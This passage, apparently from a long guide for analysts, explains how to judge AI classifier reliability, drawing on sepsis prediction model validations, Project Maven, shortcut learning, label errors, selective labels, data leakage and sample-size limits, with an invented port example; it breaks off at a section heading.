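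Epic's own documents gave the model an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, so a patient with sepsis would outscore a patient without it about four times in five. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation. They examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. As University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains, they used a definition of sepsis close to that of the US health authorities, and they left out scores from after a clinician had already intervened. The AUROC fell to 0.63. With an alert threshold from within Epic's recommended range, the counts were:

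| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the patients with sepsis, or 33%, and 12% of all the patients it flagged had sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the 843. An early warning might have helped the other 183, but staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

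Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also called their threshold low, suited to a rapid response team screening broadly, and said that doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic added that the model would probably have identified those 183 patients, who might otherwise have been missed. It also told Fierce Healthcare (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*) that customers could see the full formula and the accuracy measurements.

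The point about tuning is reasonable, but a higher threshold would not have fixed the model. It would have reduced false alarms, but also the share of cases caught, which was already only 33%. The AUROC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold.

Much of the gap came from how each side defined success. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought it addressed a less useful question. A model can do well on such a test by flagging patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis.

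University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a second Michigan study, which measured how much the timing of the model's scores matters. Among 77,000 hospitalized adults, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when the researchers counted every score from the hospital stay. That fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model's scores reflected tests and treatments that doctors had ordered because they already suspected sepsis.

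Across nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters, the model also did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients.

### The second version

Epic released a redesigned model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. To compare them, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of the cases at each one:

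| Health system | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% | Precision at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. Its results were in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, which shows that external validation can also confirm a developer's claims. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis.

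However, no single threshold suited all four health systems. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. The model also can't score patients reliably in the first hour without a blood count. The test left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count, and at Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. As of August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organizations still used the original, so "the Epic sepsis model" can mean two products with very different records.

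A good AUROC can also depend on whether the tester judges the model once per stay or hour by hour. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version without local adjustment on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used one score per stay. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours beforehand, so false alerts earlier in their stay didn't count. When the researchers judged each hour's score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly results are closer to what a nurse answering the alerts experiences.

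### New places and new times

Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and habits, and all of these change over time, so distribution shift often affects medical models. The simplest kind is a change in the base rate, which Bayes' rule can correct for. A change in what the cases look like is harder to correct for. Suppose the port gains a new trade route on which shippers call lithium-ion batteries "energy storage units". If the classifier has never seen that phrase, its sensitivity on the route may be far below 90%, and nobody can calculate the new figure from the old one.

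Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested this kind of shift with chest X-rays. A network trained at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had an AUROC of 0.802 on new X-rays from Mount Sinai, but 0.717 on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained at the NIH had an AUROC of 0.750 on X-rays from the NIH, but 0.695 on X-rays from Mount Sinai. Neither was clearly worse on X-rays from Indiana, though only 39 of those showed pneumonia, too few to reveal a moderate drop.

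The cases a model is used on can change even if it stays in the same hospital. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, tracked alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model as COVID-19 arrived. The share of patients with alerts each day rose from 9% in the week that began three weeks before a hospital's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after that case. By then, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

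The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the rise doesn't prove that the model got worse. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, and the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even correct alerts can overwhelm a ward, and procedures designed for bacterial sepsis might not suit a patient with COVID-19.

### Maven's image recognition

Changes in scenery and weather affect military image recognition. Project Maven, which the US Defense Department started in 2017, uses AI to find objects such as vehicles and buildings in drone and satellite images. In tests reported in 2024, it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. At the time, the military was already using the algorithms, which had located rocket launchers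 in Yemen and helped narrow down targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria, according to OODA Loop's *AI warfare becomes real for US military with Project Maven* (2024).

Maven's algorithms performed worse in conditions unlike their training pictures. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, reports that they performed poorly on snow in Ukraine and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. The developers had started with more than 1,500 algorithms in 2021 and 2022, and kept only about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

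The 60% and 84% are old figures for software that has since changed, and they leave out how often each side identified a target where there was none. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80% for Maven's first combat trials, but that figure can't be compared directly with the other two because the objects and pictures may have been different. According to Lawfare, some early users, special operators in Somalia, thought the software useless and disconnected it, although they later found that it could sometimes help them detect people and vehicles.

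More recent official claims are about speed and staffing. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that a team of 20 people using Maven matched or exceeded the performance of a targeting cell that had 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. That comparison was about efficiency, and a team can work faster without labeling more accurately. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia, where civilian harm rose after its introduction. The rise is a reason not to assume a gain in precision, though it doesn't show that the software caused the harm.

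An analyst reading a Maven label needs a current test on similar terrain, in similar weather and with the same sensor. A good result wouldn't show whether other information about the target is up to date. For example, Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that a school in Minab, Iran, hit by a missile in 2026 had once stood inside a military compound.

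### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can learn to use anything in its training data that tends to accompany the right answer, even if it is irrelevant. Relying on irrelevant features is called shortcut learning.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia using X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. The network had an AUROC of 0.931 on a mixture of new X-rays from both hospitals, but only 0.805 and 0.733 on the two hospitals' X-rays separately. The figure for the mixture was higher because the network could raise its scores for every X-ray from Mount Sinai. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone would have given an AUROC of 0.861.

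A network trained to tell the two hospitals apart was right more than 99.9% of the time for each, partly because of the metal markers that technicians place in a corner of the image. Recognizing the hospital was a shortcut that didn't help the pneumonia network in Indiana, where its AUROC was 0.815.

The researchers then varied the strength of the shortcut by building training sets that split the pneumonia cases differently between the hospitals but kept the overall rate at 5%. With equal rates at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With nearly all the cases at Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on new X-rays from the same hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The stronger shortcut gave the network a much higher score on the developer's test but made it worse at finding pneumonia elsewhere.

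Some COVID-19 models had a more extreme form of the same problem. Several teams had taken their X-rays of infected patients from one source and those of uninfected patients from another, so a model could use any difference between the sources to tell the two groups apart. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built networks in the same way and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals, where their predictive performance fell by half. When the researchers swapped the left-right markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, the network's odds of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient rose about a millionfold. DeGrave thought it unlikely that doctors had relied on such models, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

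External validation doesn't catch every shortcut, because some work in many hospitals. A network can recognize a patient's sex from an X-ray almost anywhere, so if more men than women in the data have the disease, it can use sex as a clue and still pass external validation. DeGrave and colleagues therefore recommend checking which parts of the image affect the result. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check the data before anyone relies on a model, by testing whether an irrelevant property, such as the image's sharpness or contrast, can separate the positive cases from the negative ones. This test found such shortcuts in one COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three curated by medical professionals.

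### Subgroups behind a good average

The overall figures for Epic's second version at the Boston-area hospitals hide large differences by age. Tuttle and colleagues used the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation:

| Age | Stays with sepsis | Sensitivity | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 35% | 0.8% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 59% | 9% | 0.86 |
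| Over 69 | 550 | 67% | 32% | 0.75 |
| All | 1,049 | 62% | 12% | 0.86 |

The model missed 35 of the 54 youngest patients with sepsis, which hardly affects the overall sensitivity because they are only 5% of the cases. With so few patients, the true sensitivity for this group could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 49%, but even 49% is well below the overall sensitivity.

The AUROC values suggest that the model's errors in the youngest and oldest patients need different fixes. The model ranks young patients well but gives most of them scores below 25, so a lower threshold for this group would catch more cases. It ranks patients over 69 less well, so moving their threshold would only exchange false alarms for misses. Improving the results for this group would require better information or a better model.

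### People who try to fool the model

A smuggler has a reason to look for a classifier's weaknesses and can change a booking until it resembles harmless ones. Past error rates are a poor guide here because they come from people who weren't trying to avoid detection or hadn't yet learned how.

Suppose that the shippers of 50 of the port's 100 dangerous containers learn to write bookings that the classifier always passes. The classifier still flags 90% of the other 50, so it now catches 45 dangerous containers instead of 90. Its sensitivity has halved, but total flags have fallen only from 585 to 540. The port could mistake that drop for ordinary variation or for a sign that cargo had become slightly safer.

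Opening unflagged containers at random would reveal the problem. Of the 9,460 containers without a flag, 55 are now dangerous, up from 10, so inspectors who opened 1,000 of them would expect to find about six dangerous ones rather than one. It also helps to use evidence that a shipper can't easily rewrite, such as a scan of the container, and to avoid revealing exactly what triggers a flag.

### Ten misses with one cause

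Ten misses can be much worse when they have a common cause. Suppose the port's 100 dangerous containers belong to five shippers with 20 each, and the classifier has a 10% chance of missing any given container. If the errors are independent, each container is a separate gamble. If each shipper uses one description for all its goods, the classifier may recognize all 20 of that shipper's containers or none of them:

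| | Independent errors | Errors shared by shipper |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of misses | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no misses | 0.003% | 59% |
| Chance of 40 or more misses | practically zero | 8% |

Shared errors don't change the average number of missed containers, but they make most periods look perfect and a few disastrous. A port that tested its classifier in a good period would not expect a bad one. The missed containers are also more likely to travel together, and a fire that starts in one can spread to the rest.

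A second model adds little protection if it misses the same cases as the first. Suppose two classifiers each miss 10% of dangerous containers. If their misses are independent, on average one dangerous container in 100 gets past both. If they were trained on the same records and fail on the same booking descriptions, ten in 100 get past both, and the models' agreement creates false confidence. A useful second check relies on different information, such as an X-ray of the container instead of another reading of the booking.

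Widely used software can spread one problem across many organizations at once. COVID-19 affected the sepsis alerts at many of the 24 hospitals within weeks of each other, so a hospital with too many alerts could not count on its neighbors having staff to spare. But once someone finds the cause, errors that share it are easier to fix than unrelated errors, which may each need a separate explanation. For example, one new rule can catch all 20 containers with the same misleading description.

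### Have newer models outgrown these failures?

Much of this evidence comes from older models, and newer ones are often better. Epic's second version clearly improves on the first. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* describes another sepsis model whose AUROC fell only from 0.85 to 0.81 outside its original data. *Beyond Overconfidence* found that recent image models stay better calibrated on unfamiliar pictures than older networks did.

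Better average performance has not removed the differences between settings. The second version of Epic's sepsis model needed thresholds from 14 to 37 at four health systems, even after local adjustment. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, lists an AUROC of 0.97 for another hospital model, TREWS, in its developers' own test, and 0.88 when hospitals tried it on new patients. An AUROC of 0.88 is still strong, but a hospital that planned around 0.97 would have overestimated the model's performance.

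A larger model or dataset does not by itself prevent shortcuts either. DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler models as well as large networks and found the same drop at new hospitals, which suggests that the data caused it. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) also notes that shortcut learning is not limited to certain model designs and that adding more data does not necessarily help. If every infected patient's X-ray comes from one source, a million more X-rays from the same sources will contain the same shortcut.

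There is less evidence of this kind on the largest general models. They were trained on far more varied material than a hospital alarm was, so they may cope better with an unfamiliar phrase or a strange picture. But their results still depend on the wording of the prompt, and *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* found mild overconfidence even in Claude Fable 5 when the evidence was buried. A newer model can be expected to make fewer errors on average, but only a test on local cases can show how many it will make at a particular port, and where.

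### What to ask for

The first thing to request is a test in the conditions of use, at the threshold staff will apply. The recent local cases behind the reliability table can be used for this test too. It should use only information that was available while the decision still had to be made, or it may repeat the mistake of the early sepsis tests. One good method, which the Boston-area hospitals used, is to run the model on real cases for a while without showing staff the results, so that the results can't influence them.

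The reliability of a sensitivity estimate depends more on the number of positive cases than on the size of the test. A vendor's test of 10,000 containers may have included only ten dangerous ones. If the classifier caught nine of those, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%.

Results by subgroup should include the number of positive cases in each group, along with the sensitivity, false positive rate and AUROC. If a group has too few cases for a useful estimate, the report should list the model's performance there as unknown rather than substitute the average.

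A log of past errors should record each confirmed false alarm and miss, with the input, the score, the model's version and the likely cause. Someone has to read the entries together, because a shared cause is hard to see in a single case. Zech and colleagues had to look through images by hand before they noticed that one department's scanners stored X-rays with the colors inverted, which the network could use to tell departments apart. If a log has no misses, probably nobody has checked the cases the model passed.

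Finally, the analyst should ask who watches for drift, meaning a gradual or sudden change in the model's inputs or results. The simplest check is to count flags. At the invented port, the count would usually vary by chance between about 540 and 630 per 10,000 containers, so 700 would need an explanation, though it may be a harmless one, such as a seasonal rise in battery shipments. Because the count can also stay normal while sensitivity falls sharply, the port should keep opening some unflagged containers at random and compare what it finds with earlier months. A new version of the model, a new scanner or a new trade route is a reason to repeat the tests even if monitoring shows no change.

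## What was the model trained on, and what was missing?

Many of the failures described so far start in the training data, because missing cases and labeling errors affect a classifier's scores. Analysts rarely get to inspect the data, but they can ask how the developer collected the cases, who labeled them, and which cases could not have been included.

### Rare cases and missing ones

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its total error over past cases. Suppose the port's classifier learned from 10,000 old bookings, of which 100 were dangerous, and only two of those hid pool chemicals. Those two bookings barely affect the total error, so training does little to correct errors on them. If both came through the same freight agent, the model may associate the danger with the agent instead of the chemicals. If the training data has no examples of a dangerous cargo, the model scores it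 by its resemblance to other bookings.

An analyst should ask how many examples of each kind of danger the training data contained, because even a large dataset may have only two examples of one kind, or none. Developers sometimes leave out difficult cases on purpose. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) cites a study on predicting autism that excluded borderline cases. Those are often the hardest to diagnose, so the model probably performed better in testing than it would in a clinic.

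### Wrong labels

Even the standard test sets that researchers use to compare models contain wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller checked ten of them in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). An algorithm flagged labels that looked wrong, and five paid workers reviewed each flagged label, or only a sample of them in the two largest sets. The researchers counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. They estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the ten sets, ranging from 0.15% in a set of handwritten digits to 10% in a set of sketches. The true rates may be higher because nobody checked the labels the algorithm didn't flag.

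About 6% of the labels in ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, were wrong. Correcting them did not change which models ranked best. But on the mislabeled photographs, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the correct labels less often. Most of the errors were systematic, and a model can learn systematic errors as easily as any other pattern.

Label errors distort a classifier's measured sensitivity more when the danger is rare. Suppose clerks wrongly record 1% of the port's 9,900 harmless containers as dangerous. The records then show 199 dangerous containers, 99 of which are harmless. The classifier flags 90 of the 100 that are really dangerous and about five of the 99 mislabeled ones, so its sensitivity appears to be 95 out of 199, or 48%, when it is really 90%. Label errors can also make the classifier look better than it is. If inspectors overlook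 the hidden goods in the same ten containers that the classifier missed, its sensitivity appears to be 100%.

The simplest check is to have a second person relabel a sample of cases without seeing the first label. The sample should include most of the positives, because they are few and each one matters a lot.

### Labels that stand in for something else

A label can be recorded correctly and still measure the wrong thing. US health systems use software to find patients who need extra help, such as dedicated nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used program using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The program was supposed to find patients with complex health needs, but its developer had trained it to predict health spending, which insurance claims record well.

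Sicker patients cost more on average, but among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons, such as barriers to care and lower trust in the health system. The program therefore gave Black patients scores that were too low for their state of health, although race was not among its inputs. At the cutoff score for automatic enrollment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a program without this gap, replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. Black patients' share of automatic enrollments rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

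Testing the scores against spending, the label the developer chose, would have revealed almost no problem. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so the scores predicted spending about equally well for both. A reliability table can't show whether the label was a poor choice either, because it compares scores only with the label in its last column.

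The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic illnesses. The switch to chronic illnesses made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which may or may not be a drawback, depending on the program's purpose. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on costs.

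Epic also used a proxy, billing codes for sepsis, and so did CBP when it counted other finds in place of terrorist weapons. At the port, a tempting proxy is whether inspectors issued a fine, because fines are easy to look up. But fines also depend on how inspectors treat a first offense and whether the shipper objects, so a model trained on them learns which shippers get fined. The analyst should ask for the exact rule used to label past cases positive and compare it with the decision the score is meant to support.

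### Outcomes known only for the cases someone chose

Port officials find out what a container held only if someone opens it. Customs administrations typically inspect 5% or less of all transactions, according to *GraphFC* (Singh, Tsai and colleagues, 2023). Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) illustrates it with bail, where a court can learn whether defendants would return for trial only by releasing them. The problem is widespread, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that developers rarely have an ideal outcome measure or a representative sample.

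If inspectors open only the 585 flagged containers, they record no misses, and the classifier's sensitivity appears to be 100%. If the developer then leaves the 9,415 unopened containers out of the next model's training data, that model has no examples of the ten dangerous ones among them. Labeling them all harmless is worse, because the model then learns to treat whatever those ten had in common as a sign of safety. Only 0.1% of the labels for unopened containers would be wrong, but they would cover a tenth of the dangerous cargo.

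Selection can also distort the labels of opened containers if the people choosing which to open have information that the model lacks. Suppose inspectors open furniture shipments only after a tip-off, and 20% of the ones they open are dangerous. If nobody enters the tip-offs in the data, the model learns that furniture carries a 20% risk, even if the rate for all furniture is well below 1%. Statistical methods can correct for selection that depended only on recorded information, but they can't account for unrecorded tip-offs. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) develops one such method for testing a model before its release, when the new cases also differ from the old ones.

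In medicine, some outcomes missing from the training data can never be recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines data from 2,497 patients treated after a cardiac arrest. Nobody can know whether 1,429 of them would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors withdrew or limited life support or something else, such as organ failure, intervened. Earlier developers often labeled all such patients as having a bad outcome. A model trained this way mostly learns when doctors used to stop treatment. Its pessimistic predictions could then lead doctors to stop treating similar patients, whose deaths would seem to confirm the predictions.

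When a patient's outcome was unknown, Shen and colleagues used estimates from three to five experts instead. Some models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well gave the other patients substantially different chances of recovery. A standard test would have missed this difference, although the expert estimates can't show which model was right.

Ports can fix this more easily, because they can open more containers. The remedy is to choose some of them at random, though not necessarily with equal chances. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that updates its fraud model with the results of its investigations. When the insurer always investigated the highest-scoring claims, the model could fail to learn the true pattern, however many claims the insurer investigated. When the insurer drew claims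 at random, giving higher-scoring claims a greater chance, the model appeared to learn the pattern correctly. The drawback is that investigators pass over some suspicious claims now in order to have a better model later.

If a port can't accept leaving flagged containers closed, it can open all of them and a random sample of the rest, giving containers just below the flagging threshold a higher chance of being chosen. It should record each container's chance of being opened so that it can estimate how many dangerous ones it missed. In that estimate, a dangerous container that had a one in 20 chance of being opened represents about 20 like it.

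More labels would help even if the labeled cases were chosen at random. Singh and colleagues took about two million customs transactions with known outcomes and hid the outcomes of a random share. The performance of existing models held fairly steady until fewer than 30% of the transactions had labels, then dropped sharply. Their own model, which also learns from unlabeled transactions by linking those with the same importer or type of goods, dropped less. But real customs officers don't choose at random, so the experiment measures only the effect of having few labels. Adding unlabeled records also doesn't show what is inside the unopened containers.

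### When the answer leaks into the data

Leakage means that a model's training or test data contain information about the answer that would not be available in real use. It makes a model look better than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a model for predicting high blood pressure whose inputs included the use of blood pressure drugs. At the port, an "inspection bay" field would have the same effect if staff fill it in only after deciding to open a container.

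Hospital billing codes are a common source of leakage, because staff finalize them after the patient has left. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict deaths in the hospital from these codes alone, using the records of 180,640 patients. The best model had an AUROC of 0.976. Its strongest predictors included codes for brain death, cardiac arrest and palliative care, which often come too late to be of use. Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 92 published models that predicted events during a hospital stay from versions of the same database, and found that 37 used billing codes from that stay. The database's documentation warns against doing this.

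A date on a piece of information isn't enough to rule out leakage. For example, hospitals mark some diagnoses as "present on admission", but staff add that mark after assigning the codes. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the computer system stored each item. An analyst can ask for a list of the model's inputs with their storage times, and compare those times with when the decision has to be made.

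Answers also leak when the test cases are too similar to the training cases. If the port puts half of a shipment's containers in the training data and half in the test data, the model can do well by recognizing the shipment. The port should put all of a shipment's containers in one set or the other, and test the model on data from later months than the training data.

Leakage has affected research on conflict too. Kapoor and Narayanan reexamined four papers on predicting civil war in which complex models had outperformed logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. All four had leakage, and after correction the complex models were not substantively better. None of the errors could have been found by reading the papers, so a vendor's written report is weak evidence that a model is free of leakage, and someone has to examine the data and the code.

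The published version of their survey (2023) counts 294 affected papers in 17 fields, and the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These totals don't show how common leakage is, because the researchers collected known cases instead of sampling papers. For a working product, a silent trial on live cases, like the one at the Boston-area hospitals, also guards against leakage, because the outcomes don't exist yet when the model makes its predictions.

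### Few examples, and an opponent who shapes them

Data on war and intelligence have several of these defects at once. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) advise commanders to ask whether the training data support a system's conclusions, how the data were collected or generated, how often they are updated, and what irregularities they might contain.

Some prediction tasks have far more relevant training data than others. Weather forecasters have enormous numbers of accurate measurements and understand the physics behind them. A model that predicts uprisings may be trained on huge numbers of news and social media posts, but however many posts the data include, they cover at most a few hundred uprisings. With so few examples, a model has little to offer over traditional intelligence analysis, according to a research summary published by CSET, a center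 at Georgetown University. A human analyst can draw on an understanding of the particular country that the data don't contain.

The opponent also influences which examples exist. An army hides its most valuable equipment, so most photographs of it come from times when the hiding failed. A model trained on them may recognize badly hidden launchers but miss well hidden ones, and a test on photographs from the same collection would not reveal this. If some of the photographed launchers were decoys, their labels are also wrong. This is a selective labels problem too, but an army can't fix it with random inspections, as the port can.

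Data about an army's own side can be skewed too. Units with poor communications may report their positions inaccurately, while a single sensor can flood the system with data from one area. Probasco and colleagues suggest wording that shows the evidence. A system could report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same warning signs, instead of "there is a 90% chance of an uprising". The analyst can then ask how many cases there were.

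### What synthetic data can repair

Developers often try to fill gaps with synthetic data, which are cases produced by a simulation or another model. Probasco and colleagues point out that simulated data help only as far as they represent reality accurately. Accuracy is easier to achieve for missiles, tanks and ships, which follow known physical laws and can be tested, than for political or social behavior.

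The port could use synthetic data for one part of its problem. The physics of X-rays is well understood, so a developer could add simulated batteries to real scans of furniture to produce thousands of images with batteries at different angles and depths. A model trained on them might well get better at finding batteries in real scans. Simulated bookings are harder to trust, because they contain only the tricks the developer thought of, and smugglers may use others.

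Synthetic cases also can't supply a base rate or a real-world miss rate. If a developer makes 10,000 variations of five real bookings, the data still contain only five examples of how smugglers behave. Leakage is also a risk, because variations of one booking can end up in both the training data and the test data. The developer should set aside some real cases before making any synthetic data, and test only on those.

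### Models with undisclosed training data

For a general language model, most of these questions have no public answer. Developers disclose little about what they trained on, and the data are too large for anyone to read. New laws have increased disclosure slightly. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and a California law with a similar aim took effect in January 2026. A summary of the main sources can show that a model learned mostly from public websites, but not how many shipping records the data included or whether their labels were right.

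The analyst can still ask when the training data end, since later products and smuggling methods will be missing. The analyst can also ask whether the vendor has trained the model further for this task. If so, everything above about labels, selection and leakage applies to that extra data, which the vendor should be able to describe. If not, as with the model that sorts tips for ICE, the category definitions in the prompt largely take the place of the training labels used in a specialised network. A prompt that asks for "suspicious" bookings therefore creates a proxy, just as a column of fines does.

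One advantage of using a general model in this way is that it has not learned from the port's own skewed inspection records. It may still have learned other people's assumptions from its training text, and nobody outside the developer can easily check which ones.

Testing the model on local labeled cases makes up for much of this secrecy, because it measures the error rate directly, whatever the training data contained. The test cases have to be new to the model. If the port tests it on bookings from a ship that later burned, the training data may include news reports that name the cargo, so the model may give the right answer even if it couldn't spot the next such booking. Unpublished cases from after the training data's cutoff date are safest. The port also shouldn't send its test cases to a service that may train on them.

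The analyst then has to ask who labeled the local cases, what the label measures, and how the port learned the outcomes, which nobody could answer about the developer's cases. A local test also can't show how the model handles kinds of danger that the test doesn't include.

### How many positive cases are enough?

Only dangerous containers can reveal a miss, so the number of known positives limits what a test can establish. Suppose a classifier misses a share m of all dangerous containers. If the misses are independent, the chance that it catches all n dangerous containers in a test is:

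P(no misses) = (1 − m)^n

With n = 30 and a true miss rate of 10%, this is 0.9^30, or about 4%. A classifier that bad would rarely get through the test without a miss, but one with a miss rate of 9% would do so about 6% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 5% and solving for m gives the highest miss rate that a perfect result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 cases the limit is 9.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer, and is easy to do in a meeting. The test needs more cases if the classifier misses any:

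| To show that the miss rate is below | Positives needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Finding enough dangerous containers to test the classifier takes many inspections. At a base rate of 1%, the port would have to open about 2,900 randomly chosen containers to find 29 dangerous ones, and about 29,900 to find 299. It can't reduce that work by testing on dangerous containers the classifier itself found, because the classifier didn't miss any of those.

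Dangerous containers found in other ways, such as through fires, tip-offs or random inspections at other ports, are more useful. They may not be typical of all dangerous cargo, so the limit strictly applies only to cargo found in the same way. The port can also create its own cases by booking test shipments under misleading descriptions, which measures how well the classifier handles the tricks the port's staff can imagine. Either kind of test is weaker if the classifier tends to make the same error on related containers. If 30 containers come from only three shippers, they may provide little more evidence than three cases, and even if the classifier misses none of the three, a miss rate of up to 63% remains plausible.

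## Is the information given to the model correct and current?

A classifier learns its weights from past cases, then scores each new case using the details its users give it. If those details are wrong, the model scores the case as described rather than the actual case, however good its training data was.

### How a wrong input produces an ordinary score

Suppose the port's classifier subtracts 3 from a booking's total when the shipper has passed ten inspections in a row. One company earned that record as a furniture maker, but last month a battery trader bought it and kept its name. Without the subtraction, the new owner's first booking would have a total of 1 and a score of 0.73, and inspectors would open the container. The subtraction lowers the total to −2 and the score to 0.12, so the container is loaded without being opened. The arithmetic is correct, and 0.12 may be a good score for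 a furniture maker with a clean record, but an analyst who sees only the score can't tell that a battery trader now owns the company.

Missing and mislabeled inputs can look normal. If a shipper's past violations are in a database that the classifier can't reach, the software may fill the empty field with a zero, the same number it would enter for a shipper with no violations. If a clerk mistypes one digit of a container number, the model may score a load of batteries using the weight of a load of chairs.

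Letting the model abstain on unfamiliar cases rarely helps with an outdated record, because the record looks like thousands of others in the training data. A local test does measure the average effect of bad inputs, as long as the testers use the data as they stood on the day and not a version corrected later. But an average over all containers is a poor guide to one whose shipper nobody has checked for seven years.

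Developers can program the software to reject a case when an important input is missing or too old. To check an input's age, the analyst needs the date of the observation, but many databases store the date when someone last saved the record, which can be years later.

### The school in Minab

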